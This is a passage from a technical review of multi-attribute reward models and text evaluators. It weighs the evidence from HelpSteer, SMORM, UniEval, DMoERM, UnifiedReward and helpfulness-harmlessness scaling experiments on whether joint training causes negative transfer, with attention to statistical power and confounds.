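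That difference is too small to rule out chance. If the two models made independent errors, its standard error over 2,985 pairs would be about 0.7 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The models answered the same items, so the true standard error is probably lower and depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 5% of the items in each category, the standard error of the difference in overall score is about 0.5 points, because small categories count as much as large ones. The observed difference is then about 1.2 standard errors. It would reach two standard errors only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 1.7% of items, but they must disagree on at least 2.2% of Chat items. These estimates don't include variation between training runs.

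Tuning also complicates the comparison. The five-attribute model used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$ and the helpfulness-only model used $2\times10^{-6}$, each chosen from a search. Giving each model its own best rate is fair, but the difference in their scores then partly reflects chance in the two searches. For scale, three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss on the same preference pairs gave overall scores from 91.5 to 92.7.

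A bigger problem is that the five-attribute model, like NVIDIA's earlier 340B model, needs a weighted sum of its outputs to get a RewardBench score. A poor choice of weights could lower that score even if its helpfulness head were as accurate as the other model's. Wang and colleagues remark that training on helpfulness alone removes the need for weights and the concern that the five objectives might conflict. They did not measure whether the objectives conflict. The experiment gives a practical reason to prefer one head when only an overall score matters, but it doesn't establish negative transfer, even at 70B.

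### Adding overall preference in small models

The most extensive results for small models come from Zhang and colleagues, whose method, SMORM, gives one backbone two kinds of output. A set of attribute heads learns ratings with the regression loss, and another head learns overall preference with the Bradley–Terry loss. They compared SMORM with a model that has only the attribute heads, and in both cases averaged the attribute outputs to get a score. These are the results in the version of July 2025, with RM-Bench as a second test of overall preference:

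| Backbone | Attribute ratings | Added preference pairs | RewardBench, attributes only | RewardBench, SMORM | RM-Bench, attributes only | RM-Bench, SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

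SMORM scored higher than the baseline in every row, by as much as 13.9 points on RewardBench. But both models in each row learned all the attributes jointly, so the table doesn't show the effect of training on one attribute alone. SMORM also had far more data. In the HelpSteer2 rows, it learned from 40,000 preference pairs on top of about 20,000 rated responses. Some of the baselines had also learned almost nothing useful. The 2B model trained on UltraFeedback's attributes scored 50.6, and guessing scores 50.

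Which dataset works better also depends on the backbone. With attribute heads only, HelpSteer2 gave the better 2B model and UltraFeedback gave the better 7B model. A comparison that changes both the attributes and the dataset could therefore give opposite results on different backbones.

The reverse comparison tests whether learning attributes makes a model worse at predicting overall preference. The 2B preference head's RewardBench score rose from 68.2 to 72.8 with UltraFeedback's attributes and from 64.2 to 71.0 with HelpSteer2's. The 7B head's score rose from 76.3 to 79.8 and from 68.5 to 77.8, respectively. Only one of the 16 category scores behind these averages fell, from 86.7 to 85.9 on Safety at 7B. These results suggest positive transfer, but the baseline scores come from an earlier paper by another team, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. The attribute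 data also included responses that the baselines were not trained on.

In a smaller experiment with a 3B model, Zhang and colleagues removed the extra data by deriving the overall preferences from UltraFeedback's own ratings, so all the labels describe the same responses. A model trained on the derived preferences alone scored 52.9 on RewardBench, and adding the attribute heads raised this to 56.4. This is the closest small-model counterpart to the 70B comparison, but the effect was in the opposite direction.

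Nearly all of the gain was in Reasoning, where the score rose from 36.7 to 49.6. The other three categories changed by −0.7, +2.7 and −0.9. On Reasoning, the model trained without the attributes preferred the wrong answer in almost two-thirds of cases, so it had probably learned a misleading cue, such as length or style. Adding the attributes brought the score up to about chance, which is a benefit but not the same as learning to recognise correct reasoning.

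In the 3B experiment, adding a Bradley–Terry loss on preferences derived from the same ratings raised the attribute heads' average score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. This added no new human or AI judgements, so at least some of SMORM's benefit to these heads comes from training on comparisons as well as ratings, rather than from combining attributes.

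In Zhang and colleagues' best-known result, a 7B model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while a 70B model that also learned from HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. The difference is within sampling error, and the 7B model was trained on the 40,000 extra preference pairs. Matching a model ten times larger is still impressive, but the result is more about added preference data than about sharing between attributes.

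### Signs of gains and losses on verbosity

Two further analyses by Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about individual attributes. In the first, they trained a 2B language model against different reward models and rated its responses on HelpSteer2's five attributes. With a reward model trained only on overall preference, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM, all five rose. This supports NVIDIA's argument that learning verbosity as a separate attribute helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. The ratings are weak evidence because they came from SMORM's own attribute heads, but a separate 7B reward model also favoured the responses from the SMORM run.

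The second analysis is more worrying. It uses RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its response pairs. In easy pairs the better response is detailed and the worse one is concise, and in hard pairs this is reversed. A working verbosity head should therefore score the better response higher than the worse one on easy pairs and lower on hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues report the average difference between the two responses' scores on a normalised scale.

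| Predicted attribute | Easy, attributes only | Easy, SMORM | Hard, attributes only | Hard, SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +0.90 | +0.26 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.33 |

Complexity has the expected signs in both models. Verbosity barely responds to style in the attribute-only model, and in SMORM its signs are the opposite of those expected. If these are raw predictions, training on overall preference as well reversed the verbosity head, which would be severe negative transfer. However, Zhang and colleagues describe verbosity as a penalty in the combined score, so the figures may already include a minus sign. In that case, SMORM's verbosity head works and is better than the attribute-only model's. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings would show which interpretation is right, but the paper doesn't report it.

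They also varied the weight on the attribute loss. At weights of 0.1 and 1, both kinds of head beat their single-task baselines. At 10, the preference head did slightly worse than a model trained on preference alone. At 0.01, the attribute heads did slightly worse than the attribute-only model, perhaps because the attribute loss had so little influence on training. Both results fit the earlier argument that a task with much larger gradients can interfere with learning another. The drops in performance were small and appeared only at the highest and lowest weights.

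### Why SMORM's theorem cannot rule out conflict

These experiments accompany the theorem, mentioned earlier, that joint training lowers the error of both the preference head and the attribute heads. The theorem assumes that bias is negligible and that one set of true backbone weights, $\theta^*$, is right for every head. It models each label as the true score from that backbone plus noise. With shared true weights, the heads have no conflicting targets for the backbone, so every additional label helps to estimate $\theta^*$.

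A case with only one backbone weight shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the best value for overall preference is $\theta_S$ and the best value for an attribute is $\theta_M$, a distance $D$ apart. Let $I_S$ and $I_M$ be the Fisher information in the two datasets, so that separate training estimates the two values with variances $1/I_S$ and $1/I_M$. If the estimates are independent, joint training produces their information-weighted average:

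$$\hat\theta=\frac{I_S\hat\theta_S+I_M\hat\theta_M}{I_S+I_M}.$$

As an estimate of the attribute's best value, this has an expected squared error of

$$\left(\frac{I_S}{I_S+I_M}\right)^2D^2+\frac{1}{I_S+I_M}.$$

The first term is the bias from compromising with overall preference, and the second is the variance. Comparing the total with $1/I_M$ shows that joint training helps only if

$$D^2<\frac{1}{I_S}+\frac{1}{I_M}.$$

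The same condition applies to the preference head. If $I_S=40$ and $I_M=20$, for example, separate training gives the attribute an error of 0.05. Joint training lowers this to about 0.034 when the two best values are 0.2 apart, but raises it to about 0.128 when they are 0.5 apart. More data makes the condition stricter, as with the two regressions discussed earlier.

The theorem sets $D=0$, which assumes that the heads do not conflict. This assumption is more reasonable for a large backbone than for a small one, because a large backbone may have enough capacity for weights that suit every head.

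### Five attributes against nineteen

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of attributes. Its model has a frozen 8B backbone and a trainable head of about 12 million weights. The head refines random numbers step by step into a set of ratings, and repeating this gives a range of plausible ratings. Unlike in ArmoRM, the attributes share this trainable head, so they can interfere with each other even though the backbone is frozen.

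A version trained on 240,000 UltraFeedback responses with five attributes scored 54.6 on RewardBench 2, while a version trained on 284,000 responses with 19 attributes scored 63.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that a richer set of attributes gives the model a more informative signal. But the second version was also trained on the many datasets used for ArmoRM, while the first was trained only on UltraFeedback. RewardBench 2 covers several areas, including safety, mathematics and factual accuracy, so a wider range of prompts and responses could explain the 9.3-point difference without any transfer between attributes.

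Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of generating ratings with the full model. It scored 65.6 when it generated all 19 ratings together and 65.1 when it generated them in the groups that occur in the training data. They suggest that generating the ratings together may make better use of relationships between attributes, but the difference equals the standard deviation of the model's score on this benchmark across ten random seeds (0.5). Both methods also use the same jointly trained model, so the comparison can't show whether separate training would have been better.

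### How often the labels disagree

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often helpfulness and another attribute favour different responses to the same prompt, excluding pairs tied on either attribute. They also generated one response per prompt with a 7B language model, scored each response on both attributes with ArmoRM, and calculated the correlation between the scores.

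| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Dataset | Label conflict | Correlation of ArmoRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 2.7% | 0.98 |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 6.7% | 0.91 |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20.2% | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 22.6% | −0.16 |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 16.4% | 0.88 |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 0.85 |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19.2% | 0.81 |

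The HelpSteer figures broadly match the rating correlations. Verbosity conflicts with helpfulness the most, but even so, the more verbose response is also the more helpful one in 77% of the pairs. UltraFeedback's attributes disagree with helpfulness surprisingly often, almost as often as complexity does in HelpSteer, so the earlier expectation of small transfer gaps on UltraFeedback is less certain. Some of the disagreement may be noise in GPT-4's ratings.

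Label conflict is different from gradient conflict. If two attributes disagree on a share $c$ of pairs, a model with a single score can have an average accuracy of at most $1-c/2$ across them. For helpfulness and verbosity, the limit is 88.7%. A model with two heads has no such limit, because it can predict that one response is more helpful and the other more verbose. Whether learning both ratings hurts the shared backbone depends on the features they require, which the conflict rate doesn't measure.

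Tsoi and Dönmez then trained 7B language models on weighted combinations of helpfulness and each other attribute. On HelpSteer, correctness and coherence each improved along with helpfulness at every weight. Complexity improved along with helpfulness at two of the five weights, and verbosity at only one. On UltraFeedback, no combination improved both attributes, despite the high correlations. The UltraFeedback models had started producing long, repetitive text, and suppressing the repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, so the apparent conflict between attributes came at least partly from how the models generated text. These experiments used language models, with one training run per setting, and do not show what happens to a reward model's accuracy.

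### What ArmoRM's separate heads can do

Those experiments used ArmoRM as a judge, so their results depend on whether its heads measure what their names suggest. An informal audit of all 19 heads found that many give similar scores. On 1,600 responses from a different preference dataset, the rank correlation was 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness heads and 0.77 between the complexity and verbosity heads. Some of the high correlations in the table above may therefore come from the judge.

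The heads' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, but their scores can still be correlated if responses vary mainly along a few directions in the representation the heads share. Perpendicular heads can also conflict when the backbone is trainable, because the gradient formula contains $JJ^\top$ between the two heads' weight vectors.

The audit also tested the heads on HelpSteer2 pairs in which one attribute differed by at least two rating points and the others by no more than one. The verbosity head ordered 95.0% of 200 such pairs correctly, and the complexity head ordered 85.7% of 35. Accuracy was 67.1% for coherence, 67.0% for helpfulness and 64.5% for correctness. On pairs chosen by overall quality, the verbosity head agreed with the overall label only 57.8% of the time. Even a perfect measure of verbosity would often differ from people's judgments of which response is better, so this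 low agreement isn't a fault.

Because ArmoRM's backbone is frozen, separately trained heads would achieve roughly the same figures. The figures support the idea that verbosity is easy to read from a representation a model already has, and so should need little of a small backbone's capacity. The low figure for helpfulness is harder to interpret because helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincide in HelpSteer2. Pairs that differ widely on one but not the other are therefore unusual, and many may be rating errors. Four heads with other names scored 71% or 72% on the helpfulness pairs, but that lead is only eight to ten of the 200 pairs.

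### How large a gap the data could reveal

Even the right experiment could miss negative transfer if the test set were too small. HelpSteer2-Preference has 352 validation pairs, with labels for overall preference. If a model is right on 70% of them, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{352}}\approx0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only one model is right on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about

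$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{352}}\approx0.017,$$

or 1.7 points. A transfer gap would have to be about 3.4 points to reach two standard errors. Detecting a gap of one point at the same level would take about 4,000 pairs.

Testing on the attribute ratings themselves doesn't help much. According to Wang and colleagues, about 27% of HelpSteer2's pairs have equal helpfulness ratings, so only about 390 of the roughly 530 validation pairs would have a preferred response. UltraFeedback has enough prompts for a test set of 4,000 pairs, but testing on its labels would measure agreement with GPT-4.

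Tuning can also create a false gap. Suppose researchers try five learning rates for every model, choose the best on 352 validation pairs, and report accuracy on the same pairs, but the five rates actually differ only by luck. With the 10% disagreement rate above, this would inflate a single-attribute model's accuracy by about 1.4 points on average. The joint model uses one learning rate for all five attributes. If that rate is chosen by average accuracy, and luck is independent across attributes, accuracy on each attribute is inflated by only about 0.6 points. The 0.8-point difference would look like negative transfer even though none exists, unless accuracy were reported on a separate test set.

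Noisy ratings make real gaps look smaller. Wang and colleagues found that HelpSteer2's repeated ratings of the same response spanned at least two points in 43.5% of cases for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness. For each attribute, about a quarter of responses received both low and high ratings.

For the overall preferences, the NVIDIA team raised agreement between annotators (kappa) from 0.49 to 0.84 by keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely. Removing pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.88. The remaining pairs are the ones on which people agree most. If joint training mainly harms close judgements, a test on these pairs will understate the damage.

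## Do other small evaluation models lose accuracy when trained on several qualities?

Researchers also train small models to grade summaries and chatbot replies on several qualities. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained an evaluator called UniEval on four qualities of summaries at once, and trained a separate copy on each quality. For every quality, the jointly trained model's scores agreed less well with human ratings than those of the copy trained on that quality alone.

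### Four qualities of a summary

UniEval uses T5-large, a language model with about 0.8 billion parameters. It takes a summary, a question such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" and, where needed, the source document or a reference summary. Its score is the probability of answering "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". It has no attribute heads, and only the question indicates which quality to judge, so the qualities share every weight, including those in the output layer.

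Zhong and colleagues made their training data by damaging good summaries, because large-scale human ratings would have cost too much. They produced 30,000 examples for each quality, half intact and half damaged. For coherence, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and for relevance they replaced several. For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a run of words. For consistency, which means agreement with the facts in the source, they changed details such as names and numbers.

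The training labels for different qualities therefore mostly belong to different texts, unlike the ratings in HelpSteer. The test is closer to HelpSteer, because people rated every summary in the SummEval benchmark on all four qualities. The same is true of Topical-Chat, a benchmark of chatbot replies on which the team repeated the experiment with four other training sets. These are the Spearman rank correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings:

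| Quality | Single-quality models | Joint model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summaries* | | | |
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.575 |
| Consistency | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.446 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.449 |
| Relevance | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.474 |
| *Chatbot replies* | | | |
| Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.514 |
| Coherence | 0.607 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
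| Engagingness | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| Groundedness (use of a given fact) | 0.511 | 0.456 | 0.575 |
| Average | 0.565 | 0.535 | 0.577 |

The summary losses can be converted to per-attribute accuracy using a second rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, a model with correlation $\tau$ orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs the same way as the human ratings. Joint training lowers $\tau$ on coherence from 0.422 to 0.374, so accuracy falls from about 71.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy falls by about 1.4 points each on consistency and relevance, and by about 0.7 on fluency. These figures are approximate because the human ratings contain ties. Losses of this size would be too small to detect reliably with HelpSteer2-Preference's validation set.

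The joint model's loss on coherence is surprising because relevance, one of the other three qualities, is so similar to it. The model trained only on relevance scores 0.543 on coherence, almost the same as the coherence model's 0.546. The joint model trained on both sets of examples and still scored only 0.495. Fluency and consistency are the more likely sources of interference, since the models trained on them alone score just 0.324 and 0.176 on coherence. Training on a closely related quality evidently didn't prevent the loss, which is a reason to be less confident that the similarity between helpfulness and correctness would prevent losses on them in HelpSteer.

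Some of the interference may come from UniEval's single output. A summary with a wrong name can be coherent, but it is labelled "No" in the consistency data. If the question has too little influence on the model's answer, training on such examples will also lower the summary's coherence score. Separate attribute heads would avoid this problem.

### Learning the qualities in sequence

Zhong and colleagues describe the losses as negative transfer and try to reduce them by introducing the qualities one at a time. For summaries, the order is coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. Whenever they add a quality, they also replay 20% of the data from the earlier ones.

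Sequential training brings the average for summaries almost back to that of the single-quality models, but the improvement is uneven. The sequential model gains 0.080 on coherence and 0.030 on fluency over the joint model, but only 0.002 on relevance, even though it is trained on relevance last. On relevance, it remains 0.037 below the single-quality model. The large gain on coherence may arise because the relevance examples contain replaced sentences, just like the coherence examples, so the last stage probably gives the model more practice at judging coherence.

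On chatbot replies, the sequential model's largest advantage over a single-quality model is on groundedness, where its Spearman correlation is 0.064 higher. However, its Pearson correlation is slightly lower than the groundedness model's (0.536 versus 0.543), so the advantage depends on the measure. The joint model scores lower than the groundedness model on both measures.

### Did all versions receive the same training?

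Before training on any of these qualities, the team trained T5 on 185,523 yes-or-no examples from related tasks, such as deciding whether a statement follows from a passage or whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Without this stage, the sequential model's average on summaries falls from 0.474 to 0.422, a larger drop than the gap between the joint and single-quality models. If the joint model had skipped this stage, that alone could explain its lower scores.

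We can tell that the single-quality models received the intermediate training because their exact scores reappear as the starting point of an experiment that removes the intermediate tasks one at a time. The joint model very probably received it too, although the evidence is less direct. The description of the training procedure presents this stage as a shared first step.

The intermediate stage also means the single-quality models had already learned from several tasks. When the researchers removed the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, the consistency model's score fell from 0.472 to 0.417. The single-quality models therefore already had some of the benefit of related training, which left joint training with less to add. Starting from plain T5 might have produced a smaller loss, or even a gain.

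Part of the loss may also come from joint training giving every quality the same number of passes over the data. The joint models trained for one to three passes, while the sequential models trained for 0.2 to 2 passes on each quality, depending on how difficult it was to learn. The paper reports one score per model and no variation between training runs, so the 0.014 loss on fluency could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for losses on seven of eight qualities, although the four scores within each benchmark come from the same joint model and are not independent.

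### Three qualities of a mathematics lesson

A more recent experiment used human ratings of the same material for both training and testing. In *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality*, Hou, Bühler and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate 16-minute segments of German mathematics lessons. Two trained observers had rated each segment on how much the students contributed to the discussion, how demanding the teacher's questions were, and how deep the explanations were. Frozen encoders processed the transcript and the sound, and a small trainable network combined their outputs. The joint model used this network for all three qualities, with a separate head for each.

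The measure is a weighted kappa between predicted and human ratings, with standard errors in brackets:

| Quality | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Student contribution | 0.528 (0.03) | 0.486 (0.04) |
| Questioning | 0.380 (0.04) | 0.382 (0.02) |
| Explanations | 0.303 (0.06) | 0.284 (0.04) |
| Average | 0.404 (0.02) | 0.384 (0.01) |

Joint training made almost no difference to the questioning score and lowered the other two. But there were only 367 segments, and the largest loss, 0.042, is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.05 if the two models' errors are independent. The comparison also favours the separate models, because Hou and colleagues report the best result for each of them but tuned the joint model for its average score.

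Student contribution, the quality with the largest loss, also relies on different evidence from the other two. A sound-only version of the joint model scored 0.465 on student contribution, 0.163 on questioning and 0.153 on explanations. A transcript-only version scored 0.364, 0.387 and 0.317, respectively. Because the losses are so uncertain, this only hints that qualities interfere more when they need different features.

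### Mixing kinds of prompt in a 1.8B reward model

Larger losses appear in an experiment on small reward models, but it mixed types of task rather than attributes. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, trained 1.8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences between responses, almost all in Chinese. The prompts asked for roleplay, chitchat or text creation, such as writing a story. Each response had one overall preference ranking, and the experiment tested every combination of the three training sets.

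| Training data | Roleplay accuracy | Chitchat accuracy | Text creation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Text creation | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

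For every kind of task, accuracy is highest when the model trains on that task alone, lower with one other task added, and lowest with both. Training on all three reduces accuracy by 4.7 points on roleplay, 2.8 on chitchat and 3.3 on text creation. If the four relevant models for a task were ranked at random, this pattern would appear only one time in twelve, and it appears for all three tasks.

However, the accuracies are so close to 50% that we can infer little from them. The best chitchat model is only 4.3 points better than guessing. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be 1.6 points, so some of these models may have learned almost nothing about their task. The preferences are also difficult to predict. GPT-4 without examples scored 56.1% on roleplay, 54.8% on chitchat and 58.9% on text creation, about the same as the small models trained on one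 task. But more accurate prediction is possible, since Quan's full system, which adds a LoRA adapter for each of several criteria, scored between 66% and 72% on the same tasks.

Another result in the same paper makes a general loss from mixing less likely. The full dataset has six categories of prompt, including two kinds of knowledge question. Separate 1.8B models for each category averaged about 58.3% accuracy, weighted by category size, while one model trained on all the data scored 58.2%. Mixing could still have reduced accuracy on roleplay if it improved accuracy on knowledge questions, but there was almost no overall loss. The roleplay model also scored 57.6% here and 56.7% in the mixing experiment, which suggests that scores can differ by about a point between runs.

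### Image and video models that gained from mixing

Recent reward models for images and video mostly gain accuracy from joint training. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a 7B model called UnifiedReward on about 236,000 examples of four tasks. Two tasks involve judging answers to questions about images or videos (understanding), and the other two involve judging images or videos generated from text descriptions (generation). Each single-task model learned from the data for only one task.

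Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem in *Visual-ERM*. Their 8B model compares an original chart, table or vector graphic (SVG) with a copy that another model made with code, and lists the errors in the copy. They compared training on one kind of image with training on all three. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model finds.

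| Task | One task | One task, more steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UnifiedReward, accuracy (%)* | | | |
| Image understanding | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Video understanding | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Image generation | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Video generation | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |
| *Visual-ERM, F1 (%)* | | | |
| Charts | 40.1 | – | 39.9 |
| Tables | 53.6 | – | 56.4 |
| SVG graphics | 26.4 | – | 28.3 |

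UnifiedReward scores 6.9 to 18.7 points higher than the single-task models. Longer training explains little of this difference, since giving the single-task models as many update steps as UnifiedReward raised their accuracy by less than two points (middle column). But those extra steps repeated the same examples, so the control doesn't show what the same amount of new data from a single task would have done.

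Visual-ERM's gains are smaller, with no noticeable change on charts. Mixing also roughly tripled the data, from 104,000–125,000 examples to 340,000. Liu and colleagues then used two of the reward models to train an 8B model that converts pictures of tables into text. The average score was 78.6 with the reward model trained on tables alone and 79.5 with the mixed one, but the table-only reward model did better on one of the three benchmarks, by 79.4 to 78.1.

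*UFEval* (Hong, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains for a 7B evaluator that judges pairs of outputs on many aspects, such as fluency or how well an image matches its description. Adding training data from other tasks raised accuracy from 60.1% to 68.6% on WildVision, a test of answers about images, and from 58.7% to 65.7% on Winoground, which tests whether images match captions. These results don't show how joint training compares with training on a single aspect, because every model in the comparison learned many aspects together. The dataset could have provided a good test of this, since each training pair has labels for about 11 aspects on average.

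### Why do the results differ?

The most important difference for HelpSteer is that mixing tasks adds new inputs. UnifiedReward's single-task model for image understanding trained on 50,000 examples, while the full model also trained on about 186,000 examples of other tasks. A reward model that learns verbosity in addition to correctness gets another rating of the same responses but no new text, so it cannot gain from more varied material. The same is true of the lesson experiment and nearly true of UniEval, whose summary training data all come from one collection of news articles.

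New data alone can't explain the results, however, since the 1.8B reward model also received new prompts and responses and did worse. The backbone's ability before training may matter too. UnifiedReward's backbone initially chose the better of two answers in only 29.6% of cases on the image-understanding test, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on image generation alone raised this to 41.0%, so examples of one task taught the model something basic about making comparisons. Visual-ERM's backbone was similarly weak at finding errors in charts, with an F1 of 3.3%, and training on tables alone raised that to 17.1%. In contrast, training the 1.8B reward model on roleplay left it at 49.8% on text creation. Joint training helps more when the tasks share a skill that the backbone lacks.

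Such cross-tests also help measure how closely two qualities are related. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of models that check written reasoning, uses published scores to compare each evaluator's performance across criteria. An evaluator that is good at judging whether a step is logically valid tends to be good at judging coherence, but not at judging whether the step is grounded in the information provided. The survey concludes that using one model for unrelated criteria will give worse results. UniEval shows that related criteria can't be assumed safe to combine either, because coherence had the largest loss among the summary qualities even though the relevance model could judge it well.

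Noisy labels may have contributed to the 1.8B reward model's drops in accuracy, since its human annotators agreed on only 74% of comparisons. But UniEval also lost accuracy, and its labels came from fixed rules. Those labels have some errors (deleting an unimportant phrase can leave a sentence fluent, for instance), but none that come from annotators disagreeing. Joint training can therefore reduce accuracy even without that kind of noise.

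The balance of the data can also change the direction of the effect within one model. In a smaller experiment with UnifiedReward, the team kept video generation at 10,000 examples and increased each of the other three tasks from 10,000 to 30,000. Accuracy on video generation fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, while accuracy on the other tasks rose by between 2.9 and 3.9 points. With 30,000 examples of all four tasks, accuracy on video generation rose to 72.9%. HelpSteer's five attributes are balanced because every response has all five ratings. The ten-output Mistral-7B model is at greater risk of this problem because its verbosity ratings come only from the smaller of its two datasets.

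## Does the loss shrink as models grow?

Larger models usually lose less from joint training than smaller ones, and some gain from it. Four of the five experiments below that varied model size fit this pattern. In the fifth, on graph networks, joint training did just as badly in a network 64 times wider. None of the five compares a reward model trained on several attributes with single-attribute models, so the evidence for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback is indirect.

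The reward-model results described earlier are weak evidence on whether the loss shrinks with size. Adding attributes helped a 3B model and slightly lowered a 70B model's score, but the drop could be due to chance, and the two models differ in training data, loss function and backbone. SMORM's gains at 2B and 7B show no consistent trend with size, and those two backbones come from different model families.

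### Helpfulness and harmlessness from 13M to 52B

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the widest range of sizes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they trained reward models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each is roughly four times as large as the one before, so five of the seven are below 8 billion.

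The training data came from crowdworkers who talked to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the reward model learned to score lower. The two datasets contain separate conversations, and no pair of responses has a label for both qualities. The reward model gives one score for both qualities, with no separate heads.

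Bai and colleagues varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other. A model that has seen only helpfulness data prefers the response that does what the user asks, which is usually the wrong choice when the request is harmful, such as one for help with a bank robbery. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Relative to each model's best accuracy, the larger models' accuracy varied less across the middle mixtures and dropped steeply only near the two ends.

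This experiment doesn't measure the transfer gap. An even mixture contains only 21,000 helpfulness comparisons, half as many as the all-helpfulness data, so a model trained on it could be less accurate simply because it has less to learn from. The likely size of this effect follows from a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to models trained on helpfulness alone, with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons:

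$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

If the logarithms are natural, halving the data subtracts about one point at every model size. Increasing the model from 13M to 52B parameters adds about 5.8 points.

A second test kept all the data and changed only the weight $\lambda$ on harmlessness:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

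Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13M model and by 1.5% in the 52B model. These are probably percentage points, since the paper gives the same figures for the rise in the error rate. If so, the smallest model lost more accuracy from reweighting than it would gain, by the formula, from growing to 52B.

This comparison is also between joint models. It measures how much accuracy on one objective falls when training shifts towards the other. A model could be insensitive to $\lambda$ and still judge helpfulness less accurately than a model trained on helpfulness alone.

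### Why larger models tolerate the mixture better

Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first work out which kind of conversation they are reading and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models may do this better. A simple calculation shows how this could produce their results. Suppose that a model can't tell which dataset some pairs come from, and that the compliant response is always right in the helpfulness pairs and always wrong in the harmlessness pairs. If there are $N_H$ and $N_R$ such pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the compliant response scores higher by

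$$\log\frac{N_H}{\lambda N_R}.$$

Bai and colleagues' main dataset has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the ambiguous pairs occur in the same proportion, the difference in scores is +0.78 at $\lambda=1$ and −1.52 at $\lambda=10$. The model therefore gets all the ambiguous helpfulness pairs right at $\lambda=1$ and all of them wrong at $\lambda=10$. On this account, about 7.4% of the helpfulness pairs are ambiguous to the smallest model and about 1.5% to the largest.

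Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Using only ten harmful examples, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to distinguish harmful prompts from helpful ones. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random helpful one 86% of the time with a 13M model and 94% of the time with the 52B model.

If this is why size helps, the benefit may not extend to HelpSteer, because a separate head for each attribute already shows which quality a label refers to. This explanation is more relevant to single-output evaluators such as UniEval.

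Bai and colleagues also mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness data with human comparisons of summaries. This time they had separate models for comparison, one trained only on the summaries and one only on the conversations. Large models trained on the mixture were as accurate on both kinds of data as the separate models. This experiment comes closer to measuring the transfer gap, though still between datasets. The result suggests that the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is unusual.

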